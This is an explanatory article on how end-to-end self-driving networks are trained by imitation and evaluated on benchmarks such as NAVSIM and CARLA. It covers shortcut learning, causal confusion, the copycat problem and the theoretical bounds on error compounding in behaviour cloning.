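# Bias, Overfitting and Imitation in End-to-End Self-Driving Systems

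## How a car is trained to drive by example

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns a car's sensor readings into a driving decision, either a path for the next few seconds or the steering and speed. Engineers train most such networks on recordings of competent driving. The network receives the recorded sensor data, and training adjusts it to bring its output closer to what the driver did. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines end-to-end systems as programs that are differentiable all the way from raw sensor data to plan. This means that engineers can calculate how a small change to any number inside the program would change its output. Training can therefore use a single error measured at the output to correct every part of the network.

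### One network in place of a pipeline

For more than two decades, most developers instead built self-driving systems from separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual pipeline: one module locates the car on a map, a perception module finds and classifies the objects around it, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The modules pass each other compact descriptions. For a pedestrian at a crossing, the perception module outputs a box with a position and a speed, the prediction module uses it to forecast a track, and the planning module slows the car in response.

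Such a system is fairly easy to debug because an engineer can inspect the box and the forecast to find out which was wrong. Chen and colleagues point to two drawbacks. The first is that errors and omissions accumulate along the chain. If the box leaves out which way the pedestrian is facing, no later module can recover it. The second is that the modules are optimized for different targets. Developers tune a detector for its average precision over all objects, although missing one pedestrian in the car's path matters far more than missing ten cars parked behind it. And if the planner consists of hand-written rules, someone must have anticipated the situation.

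An end-to-end model passes learned numerical features from part to part, and its developers train all the parts together on the quality of the final plan. Some of the strongest systems in Chen and colleagues' survey still have separate perception, prediction and planning components with readable outputs. They count as end-to-end because training passes the planning error back through all their components. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this the modular end-to-end approach and describes a more recent turn to generative models, including some developed from language models. These include vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and can produce words as well as a path.

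The idea dates back to at least 1988, when ALVINN, a simple neural network, produced steering output from camera and laser range finder input. Nvidia's 2016 network learned to steer from camera input alone, though Nebot and Berrio Perez note that it handled only relatively simple highway driving.

Several makers now describe the systems in their cars this way. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's driving software, explained the company's design in a post after an October 2025 conference talk. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as writing that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (gradients are the corrections that training computes). The London company Wayve told The Robot Report in February 2026 that a single network, trained on data from more than 70 countries, had replaced the "sense-plan-act" architecture.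 In March the Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) announced VLA 2.0 as an end-to-end system, in contrast to "traditional modular" stacks, but said a human must still supervise it. NVIDIA supplies Mercedes-Benz with an end-to-end network that drives the car, and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes is opening that product to early users in some Californian cities in December 2026.

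Waymo, which runs the largest of the driverless services discussed here, rejects the description of its system as purely end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that its engineers train with an error signal that runs through the whole model, but that the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer "non-negotiable" and warns of "black box failures" in systems that go straight from pixels to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and a car can't go back and try again.

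Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* takes the 2025 post as evidence that the two companies train in much the same way. That seems right about training, but the clearest difference in what the companies have published is what Waymo puts around the learned driver. Shirouzu's *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, a Reuters report of July 2026, likewise groups Wayve with Tesla and places Waymo halfway. All of this relies on the companies' own descriptions, which outsiders have little means of checking.

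### One frame through training

The basic method is behaviour cloning. Its raw material is a dataset *D* of pairs: a situation *s*, meaning everything the sensors recorded at one moment, and the action *a* that the expert took there. The expert may be a human driver or, in a simulator, a program with full knowledge of where everything is. The network, written π with adjustable internal numbers θ, maps a situation to an action. Training looks for the θ that makes the average mismatch as small as possible:

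$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\,\big]$$

Here ℓ, the loss, measures the distance between the network's action and the expert's. Some networks output steering and pedal commands directly, which makes them specific to the car that produced the recordings. Others output waypoints, the positions the car should reach at set times, and a conventional controller follows them. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between the two.

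As an example of the formula, suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second towards a crossing that a pedestrian has just stepped onto, and the human driver has begun to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The frame could use the format of NAVSIM, a benchmark described below: images from eight cameras, a laser scan, and the ego status, which is the car's own speed, its acceleration and a navigation command such as "straight". The target is the car's position every half second for the next four seconds. In the recording, the car has travelled 3.75 metres after half a second, 7 metres after one second and 12 metres after two, and it stops at 16 metres after four seconds.

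Early in training, the network might output a path at constant speed, which ends at 32 metres. The first of its eight waypoints is 0.25 metres from the recorded one, and the last is 16 metres away. The average error, about 6.4 metres, is the loss. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards from the loss to compute, for every number in the network, whether a small increase or decrease would bring the waypoints closer to the recording. The training program makes these changes and repeats the process with the next batch of frames, going through the dataset many times.

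The loss depends only on the eight waypoints, not on the pedestrian, and anything in the input that helps to predict them will lower it. In this frame, a network could predict them easily by ignoring the cameras and extrapolating the ego status. A speed of 8 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², continued for four seconds, give exactly 16 metres, so its loss would be zero.

The formula also treats each frame as an independent draw from the dataset. On the road, each action affects what happens next, so small errors can lead the car into situations that the expert never recorded. To address this, many developers add a second phase, reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to increase a reward, usually in simulation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe imitation as the first of two steps. They say this step produces a driver with natural, human-like habits but little competence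 in rare situations.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the trained model recorded sensor data and scores the plan it produces, but the plan does not affect what the model receives next. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car carries out the model's decision, which affects the next sensor readings. If a model brakes late at the crossing, the open-loop test records a somewhat larger error, while in the closed-loop test the car hits someone.

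Open-loop tests are easy to run and can use real images. Closed-loop tests are slow and risky on public roads, so researchers mostly run them in simulators, whose images and traffic differ from real ones. The most common research benchmarks make different compromises between the two kinds of test.

nuScenes is a set of real recordings that its makers assembled for detecting objects, and researchers later adopted it for planning. The usual planning score is the displacement error, the average distance between the planned and the recorded positions, which is the same quantity as the loss in the example above. It has an obvious defect as a measure of driving. At a parked van, passing wide and waiting behind may both be safe, but the error punishes whichever the recorded driver did not choose. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark of that name, adds that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios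 involve trivial straight driving, which lets a model score well by extrapolation.

NAVSIM keeps the real images and changes the scoring. The model receives one moment of sensor data, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along the path on a map seen from above, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

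$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

| Subscore | What it measures | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian through the car's own fault, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | multiplies the rest |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | 0 for leaving the road surface, otherwise 1 | multiplies the rest |
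| Ego progress (EP) | distance along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner found safely possible | weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car, at its current speed and heading, ever comes too close in time to hitting something, otherwise 1 | weight 5 |
| Comfort (C) | acceleration and jerk compared with fixed limits | weight 2 |

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from the rule-based planner and a 2023 competition. The paper reports that equal weights would not have changed the top three in its 2024 competition. At the crossing, the constant-speed path hits the pedestrian, so it scores 0 no matter how smooth it is. A path that stops gently at 12 metres, when it could safely have gone 16, has a progress score of 0.75 and a total score of about 0.90. Papers usually report these scores multiplied by 100.

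The evaluator computes a score for each scene and then averages the scores, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating the result from averaged subscores. For UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, putting the published average subscores into the formula gives 79.3, while its actual score is 83.4. The recalculated score comes out too low when the same scenes do badly on several subscores, because multiplying the averages penalises those scenes more than once.

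NAVSIM also removes the easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that simply holds its speed and heading scores 79, against 91 for the human driver. After filtering, the scores are 22 and 95, with about 103,000 samples left for training and 12,000 for testing. To check whether the PDM score reflects real driving, NAVSIM tests a range of planners in a closed-loop simulator. The PDM score agreed with the closed-loop results much better than displacement errors did. Because the simulator could not produce camera images, the planners in this comparison were privileged, meaning they received the true positions of objects and a detailed map. Applying the result to models that depend on cameras is therefore an extrapolation.

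The second version, NAVSIM v2, moves partway towards closed-loop testing. It adds a stage in which the model has to plan again from artificial images rendered around places the car might plausibly have reached, with traffic that reacts (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, *Driving on Memory*, 2026). The extended score also covers driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a further comfort measure. The model is not penalised for breaking a rule where the human driver broke it too (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026).

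CARLA is a driving simulator built on a game engine, and it runs fully closed-loop tests. Its main measure, the driving score, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Bench2Drive is a benchmark within CARLA with 220 routes, five for each of 44 situations that require interaction with other traffic. Its training data come from a privileged expert that drove in 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, and *DriveDPO* (2025) defines a successful route as one where the car reaches the destination within the time limit and without a traffic violation. A model that finishes most routes but commits one violation on each can therefore have a respectable driving score and a poor success rate.

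### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers have several terms for the ways a model can match its examples and still drive badly. The terms overlap, and papers do not always use them consistently.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what the recordings contain and what the car will encounter. If three quarters of the recordings show straight driving, a model can do well on average while handling turns badly, which is a problem for a car in a dense city centre, where turns are frequent. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the situations in training and those in use, including differences that arise later, such as a new type of traffic signal.

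Overfitting happens when the model fits details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose every recorded driver stopped at a junction with a blue shopfront on the corner. A large enough network can learn to associate the shopfront with stopping, and will then make the wrong decision at the next junction. The standard remedy is to test on recordings from places not in the training data.

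A shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the data for a reason that does not hold in general, is harder to catch. In the crossing example, the shortcut is to extrapolate the car's speed and deceleration. Recordings from another city will not expose it, because drivers there also start braking before they stop. The rule fails when the car itself has to start braking, because the ego status then contains no deceleration to extrapolate.

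Causal confusion means that the model treats something that accompanies or follows the expert's action as its cause. At a red light, for example, the cars in the next lane usually stop too. A network trained on such scenes may learn to brake because the neighbours brake. It would then run the light when the next lane is empty, or stop on green beside a queue of cars waiting to turn. Chen and colleagues list causal confusion and the drift into unfamiliar situations as two common problems of behaviour cloning. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the neighbours stop in those as well. A scene in which the neighbours' behaviour does not match the light distinguishes the two explanations for braking.

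### What it would mean to understand a scene

Löwens and colleagues argue that a score "does not by itself identify which information the model used", although people often take a high score as a sign that the model understands the traffic in front of it. A more direct test is to change one fact in a scene and compare the model's plans before and after. The plan should change in the right direction if the fact bears on how a good driver should act, and otherwise stay the same within a small tolerance.

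At the crossing, one could remove the pedestrian from the images and leave everything else unchanged, including the speed and deceleration readings. The plan should then continue through the crossing. One could then put the pedestrian back, but in a grey coat instead of a red one, and the plan should again end at 16 metres. Both tests are necessary because a model that brakes at every crossing passes the coat test but fails the empty-road test, while a model that responds to any change in the picture may do the reverse.

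The test requires someone to judge which facts are relevant. A ball rolling into the road, for example, matters because a child may follow it. If the photographs are edited, the network may respond to traces of the editing. A simulator avoids that problem, but its images look artificial. Passing the test shows only that the network handled the changes the testers tried.

On one view, a model that responded correctly to every change that matters to driving would understand the scene, and no further test would be needed. Examiners judge human learners in much the same way, by what they do at junctions. An internal picture of the road would not make a car safer if it never affected the steering, and a network that steered correctly through every variation would be no more dangerous without one.

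The opposing view requires the network to plan from an internal model of the scene, meaning some state that represents the pedestrian, her position and her likely movement. The best argument for this view is that a very large table of memorised responses could pass any finite list of tests and still fail on the next untested change. If the network represents the pedestrian as an object that moves and can be hit, there is some reason to expect it to behave sensibly when she appears in an unfamiliar place or on a scooter.

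Engineers disagree along somewhat similar lines, but for practical reasons. Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that older systems first describe the surroundings in full and then add a layer that makes decisions, whereas his company's network goes from sensors to actions. Waymo keeps explicit objects and road elements so that a separate program can check the plan against them. But an accurate list of objects does not prove that the plan depends on the list. If a network also passes learned features to its planning part, the list could correctly include a pedestrian even though the car braked because of its ego status. Ruling that out would require altering the internal representation of the pedestrian and checking whether the planned path changes, which is the same test applied inside the network.

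## Why copying a good driver need not produce good driving

A network can have a low average error on the expert's recordings and still make many mistakes on the road. Theorists have worked out how much larger the error can be there under various assumptions, but driving only partly meets those assumptions.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as follows. Divide a drive into *T* decisions, and suppose that each action either matches the expert's or is wrong. Let *e* be the average probability that the network acts wrongly in situations the expert meets. Each decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is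 the expected total cost of a drive. Then, for a network π and an expert π\*,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2$$

The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert might have met. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most *e*ₜ, the network's error rate on the expert's situations at that step. The proof assumes nothing about what happens afterwards. The network may be wrong at every step from *t* onwards, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps:

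$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

A car that decides ten times a second makes 600 decisions in a minute. Suppose it errs on one in a thousand. If something corrects each mistake at once, the expected number of wrong steps is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. If the car never recovers, step *t* is right only when all of the first *t* decisions were right, which has probability 0.999ᵗ. The expected number of wrong steps is then

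$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right) \approx 149$$

The chance of at least one mistake during the minute is 45%, and a minute with a mistake loses about 330 steps on average.

| Driving time | Steps | Wrong steps if corrected at once | Wrong steps if never recovered | The bound *eT*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 seconds | 60 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 12 seconds | 120 | 0.12 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
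| 1 minute | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 6 | 5,003 | 36,000 |

If the car does not recover from a mistake, doubling the time from 6 to 12 seconds nearly quadruples the damage, which is the quadratic growth in the theorem. Over ten minutes, the bound exceeds the number of steps, so it is no longer informative.

Whether a car is nearer to 0.6 or to 149 depends on recovery. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *uTe*, which grows only in proportion to time. But *e* now means the error rate in situations the network itself gets into, and recordings of the expert do not reveal that rate. (DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, gets round this by asking the expert what to do in those situations.)

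Drivers can physically recover from most mistakes. A competent driver who is 20 centimetres off the lane centre steers back within a couple of seconds, so *u* is small, although there are exceptions, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. But good drivers are seldom badly placed, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. The requirement that costs lie between 0 and 1 is harmless, since one can choose the scale. The requirement that an action be simply right or wrong fits steering poorly, and this matters a good deal.

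### An extra input that makes the driver worse

The bound counts all mistakes alike and does not explain their causes. One cause is causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks of the same design that learn to drive from camera images. One network's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other network gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings, but the one whose images include the light drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

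In the causal graph for this example, arrows run from causes to effects. The previous situation and the driver's previous action both have arrows to everything in the present situation, including the pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the brake light. Only some parts of the present situation, such as the pedestrian's position, have an arrow to the driver's present action. The brake light has none because the driver does not consult it. The light and the present action are still correlated in the recordings because both depend on the previous moment: the pedestrian made the driver brake then, which lit the light, and she is still in the road now. De Haan and colleagues call the previous situation and action a confounder, a common cause that links two things when neither causes the other.

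An invented example shows why training would favour a network that copies the light. Suppose a minute of recording, at ten frames a second, contains two stops with four seconds of braking each. A network that copies the light is wrong when braking begins, because the light is still off, and again when braking ends, which makes four errors in 600 frames. A network that looks for the pedestrian but misses her in a tenth of the braking frames makes eight errors. The first network has the lower loss, but it would never stop the car. On the road the light shows the network's own braking, so when someone steps out the light is off, the network does not brake, and the light stays off. Masking the dashboard removes a good predictor, so the recordings are harder to fit, but the driving improves. The example also shows a weakness in *e* as a measure, since two of the four errors fall on the frames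 where the driver had to decide to brake.

More recordings may not be enough for the network to work out the true cause of braking. Recordings supply the probability that the driver brakes *when the light is on*, written *P*(*A* | *X*) in causal inference. A network that drives for itself needs the probability that the driver would brake *if someone switched the light on* and left everything else alone, written *P*(*A* | do(*X*)). If the light and the pedestrian appeared together in every recorded frame, "brake for the light" and "brake for the pedestrian" would fit the data equally well, however many frames there were. Each of *n* possible causes either affects the driver's action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, which is over a million for 20 causes. De Haan and colleagues prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that predicting the driver's response to such interventions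 requires the correct graph, and they point out that observation alone cannot identify it in general. Experiments can, for example by switching on the light on an empty road and checking whether the driver brakes.

The formal argument assumes that the situation is already divided into separate factors, such as "light" and "pedestrian". A network that receives pixels from a camera has to find these factors as well as work out which ones cause the driver's actions. Experimenting on a human driver in traffic is also dangerous in the cases that matter most.

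### Is causal confusion a separate problem?

In the brake-light example, the few frames where the driver starts to brake while the light is off do distinguish the two rules. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) base their objection in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* on this kind of fact. They argue that the failure is ordinary covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the frequency of situations changes but the right action in each does not. In their example, a network has learned that the last action predicts the next one. As it approaches a yellow light, it brakes once by mistake, this braking becomes an input to its next decision, and the car keeps braking.

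They argue that there is no true confounder here, because the previous situation and action are recorded. Behaviour cloning would find the expert's rule if it had unlimited recordings covering every combination of circumstances and a network flexible enough to represent that rule. They therefore attribute cloning's failures to too little data or too limited a network. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had found cloning weak, and obtained reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

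Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning would go wrong even with infinite data in one case, where the expert acted on something the sensors did not record. Human drivers often do this, for example when they hear a siren before the ambulance is visible or remember where schoolchildren cross. In such cases, causal confusion is a problem in its own right. For cues such as the car's own recent motion, their argument seems to me the stronger one in principle, but no one has "unlimited recordings that cover every combination".

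Training time can run short as well as data. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* is a set of slides by Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who head Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems whose modular design competes with end-to-end ones. It includes a theorem about a made-up task with three sensors, each wrong independently with a small probability *q*. Two are easy to read, like radar, and the third is hard, like a camera. Training a separate reader for each sensor and taking a majority vote gives an error of order *q*². A single network trained on all three inputs stays at an error of about *q* for 1/*q* times as long as it would take to learn the hard sensor alone. If *q* is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, while the single network needs a thousand times as much training as the hard sensor alone to get its error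 below one in a thousand. A plausible reason is that once the network relies on an easy cue, it can learn the hard one only from the rare frames where the easy cue fails. The same would apply to the brake light. The theorem covers only this made-up task and one standard training algorithm, so the factor of a thousand is not an estimate for any car.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes based on how closely the network can match the expert and which situations the expert has encountered.

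| Regime | Can the network represent the expert's rule? | Has the expert been where the network goes? | Worst extra cost of cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not needed for their argument | None, given unlimited data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least 1/*C* as often as the network | The smaller of *uCeT* and *eT*² |
| Hard | No | Not everywhere | *eT*² |

The constant *C* is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the network visits a situation to how often the expert does. If the network spends 5% of its time near the lane edge and the expert spends 1%, the ratio there is 5. With *C* = 5 and *u* = 1, the bound for the one-minute example falls from 360 to 3. Above *C* = 600, the condition no longer improves the bound. Spencer and colleagues show that, in the Goldilocks regime, a developer with a simulator can remove the factor *C* without consulting the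 expert again. The developer uses the simulator to find which situations the network reaches, then gives more weight in training to the recordings that resemble them.

They speculate that many real problems are of the Goldilocks kind, but common research benchmarks fell in the easy regime. On seven standard control tasks, with 25 recordings each, plain cloning nearly always came within the expert's margin of error, so those tasks are a poor guide to driving. A car probably moves between regimes. Ordinary drivers wander in their lanes often enough for a large fleet to record how they return, but almost nobody records how to get out of an oncoming lane at speed. A network without audio input cannot represent the driver's rule for responding to the siren, which rules out the easy regime for those moments.

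### When error need not grow with time

For the easy regime there is now a much stronger result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a network that assigns a probability to each possible action. They train it with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and is one of |Π| candidate drivers that the network could represent. Total reward for a drive lies between 0 and *R*. After training on *n* complete drives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

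$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

*J* stands for reward, so the left side is the network's shortfall. The number of decisions does not appear on the right. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 14,000 recorded drives guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of *R*, whether a drive lasts a minute or an hour. If the reward accrues at every step, *R* grows with *T*, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to time rather than to its square.

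This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. Both proofs use the fact that the network and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given. At one error per thousand steps, 45% of one-minute drives contain a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead consider the share of drives that contain any disagreement. Under their conditions, that share shrinks as the number of recorded drives grows, regardless of how long each drive is.

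Driving easily meets one of those conditions because the same network makes every decision, whereas the older theory often allowed a separate rule for each step. The other conditions are harder to meet. Many driving networks train on the distance between waypoints, as in the pedestrian crossing example, rather than on the logarithmic loss. The expert is probably not among the candidates, for the reasons just given, and Foster and colleagues do not study that case thoroughly. Human drivers also vary. For an expert who varies, the guaranteed shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of *n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many drives. With a reward at every step, the number of drives required can again grow with the square of *T*. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed level or shrank as the task got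 longer, which is encouraging, but neither task has other road users.

### Steering is not a choice between right and wrong

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, and a network will almost never output exactly the driver's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function of one variable to within about 1/*n* from *n* noise-free examples, and still have an expected error of 1 if each output is scored only as right or wrong. The bound *eT*² is useless when *e* = 1, and the distance between probability distributions that Foster and colleagues rely on fails for the same reason. Dividing the angles into bins restores a right and a wrong answer, but leaves a rounding error that can itself grow.

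Their main theorem concerns systems that look harmless. The expert is smooth and predictable, and the system is stable, so disturbances die away exponentially both when it is left alone and when the expert is in control. The learner has only recordings and does not know how the system responds to actions. The learned driver is "simple", meaning that it reacts smoothly to the present state, with at most some random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. For some systems of this kind, the error on the expert's data can be tiny, but the worst-case error in use over T steps is at least proportional to that error times 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling. The value of 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

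In a simplified one-dimensional example, a small deviation *x* becomes either 1.05*x* or −1.05*x* at the next step, plus the driver's correction. The expert never deviates, so the recordings can't be used to tell which case applies. A correction that cancels the deviation in one case more than doubles its size in the other, and with no correction it grows by 5% per step in both. The full proof uses systems that would settle without any correction. A simple driver that copies the expert in the recorded direction makes them unstable in an unrecorded one.

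When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on such a system, the networks' error when controlling it rose while their error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than every learned driver, and plain cloning was the worst of the learned drivers. Networks that committed to sequences of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth in error.

The theorem's assumptions only partly fit a car. The constant 1.05 is specific to the constructed system. Engineers also know fairly well how a car responds to its steering wheel, and that knowledge is built in where a conventional controller follows the network's waypoints. The theorem applies only to a learner that lacks this knowledge. How other traffic will react and what the cameras will see next remain unknown. Many newer planners are also not simple in the theorem's sense, because they use past frames or choose among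 several distinct paths. Committing to sequences of actions has a drawback on the road, because eight actions at ten per second mean 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the expert's recordings spread smoothly over the surrounding states and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. Slightly imperfect driving may therefore be more useful to copy than perfect driving. If the system is unstable without the expert's corrections and has enough dimensions, no method that relies on recordings alone can guarantee avoiding exponential growth.

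### When the common action is the wrong one

All of these results measure how closely the network matches the expert, and a perfect copy would inherit the expert's faults. In their Mobileye slides, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that a network trained to predict what a human would do next prefers "common & incorrect" behaviour to "rare & correct". Their main example is the stop sign, where most drivers slow down without fully stopping. They also mention reckless drivers and drivers who cut into queues.

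Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers roll past a stop sign at 8 km/h and the other 20 stop. A network that predicts probabilities will learn to give rolling 80% and stopping 20%. If the car then takes the most probable action, it rolls through every time, which is worse than the drivers it learned from. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it breaks the rule as often as they do. A network trained to minimise the squared error in speed would cross the line at the average speed of 6.4 km/h, which none of the drivers did. More recordings would only make the 80% estimate more precise, and under Foster and colleagues' theorem, copying the habit would count as a success.

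The argument holds for habits that most drivers share, but not for scattered lapses. If 100 drivers each brake late once, all in different places, the most common action is still right everywhere, and a network that copies that action could drive more steadily than any of them. The network may also learn to tell good driving from bad if something in its input distinguishes them.

Developers can remove bad examples before training. In the Mobileye blog post *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) cite Elon Musk's example of rolling stops, which had to be removed from the training data for Tesla's system. They remark that this moves hand-written rules from the car's software into the preparation of its data, where bugs may be harder to find. Mobileye has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point holds because someone has to decide which human habits are faults.

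Right behaviour can also be hard to learn because the situation that calls for it is rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a small network for which 90% of training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers. These examples push the network back and forth at random. After *N* training steps, a rare case with frequency *p* has contributed a consistent push of about *pN*, against accumulated noise of about √(*N*/*d*), where *d* is the number of input dimensions. The rare case stands out only when *N* reaches roughly 1/(*dp*²), so a case ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps. The calculation is for a toy network, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it does not rule out end-to-end learning. Developers can also raise *p* by showing the network a rare case more often than it occurs, provided they have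 recognised the case and have a recording of it.

Finding such cases takes time too. In the 2024 post, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a million cars that each drive an hour a day and fail once per million hours, with the failures spread evenly over 1,000 distinct faults. To make the cars ten times safer, the maker must fix about 900 of these faults, which they estimate would take three years at one fix a day. That seems too optimistic on their own assumptions. Failures become less frequent as the maker fixes faults, so the expected time is over six years. They admit that nobody knows how the real faults are distributed.

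The case for training separate modules instead of one end-to-end system goes back to *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016). Directly confirming that a system fails less than once in a billion cases takes about a billion examples. If a failure requires three things to go wrong together, each nearly independent of the others and with a probability of one in a million, the combined probability is about 10⁻¹⁸, and some 16 million examples without any of the three would be enough to support the one-in-a-billion claim. This smaller number is enough only if the three are nearly independent. Heavy fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at once, and then the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The calculation also assumes that the car almost never fails when every module has worked, which leaves out misjudging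 whether another driver will give way.

An end-to-end network can get part of the same benefit if it also learns to output which objects are around the car, as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept in the 2024 post. The network can then learn from an unusual tractor parked on the verge, even though the tractor did not change how the driver steered. This gives it some training in recognising such a tractor before one appears in its own lane.

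## Experiments in which the car copies its own past motion

Suppose a car waits 20 seconds at a red light and records 200 frames, ten per second. In the first 199 frames, the light is red and the driver keeps the car still. In the last frame, the light is green and the driver presses the accelerator. A network trained on this recording could learn to respond to the light, but it could also learn to keep the car still whenever it is already still. That rule needs only the car's speed and is right on 199 of the 200 frames. A network that uses the light but misclassifies it in 2% of frames makes about four errors, so the rule that ignores the light has the lower loss.

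On the road, the network that uses the traffic light starts the car almost as soon as the light changes. The network that copies past motion never starts it, because its error feeds back into its own input, as in the brake-light example. The car stays still, so the next speed reading is again zero and the network again predicts no motion. Training on a thousand such recordings would not help, because copying past motion is also correct on 99.5% of their frames.

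The copycat problem is a model's tendency to predict the next action from the car's recent motion instead of from the scene. It is an awkward form of causal confusion because a driving model usually needs information about how the car is moving. The model can get this information from a speed reading, past positions, or the difference between successive camera images.

### Hiding the past

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, described the problem early. The researchers trained a planner on about 60 days of human driving, which the paper counts as 30 million examples in one place and 26 million in another. The planner was not fully end-to-end, because its input was a top-down drawing of the scene made by a separate perception system. The drawing showed the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of points. Bansal and colleagues warned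 that a network could "cheat" by extending the trail. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down. When the network drove the car itself, it would then never stop, because the trail would show the car slowing only if the network had already slowed it.

To fix this, they erased the trail of the car's past positions in half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. In those examples, the network can lower its loss only by using the rest of the drawing. They also left out long stretches in which the car stood still, so fewer frames favoured standing still.

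The paper doesn't show how much the erasing helped, because every model it tested used it. With the trail erased half the time, the plain imitation model handled stop signs, red lights and lane following in simple closed-loop simulations, but it did badly at anything harder. In 20 variations of a street with a parked car, it passed the car in 20%, hit it in 50% and got stuck behind it in 30%. It also failed in all 20 trials that began with the car out of position on the approach to a bend. Bansal and colleagues concluded from these failures that 30 million examples were not enough.

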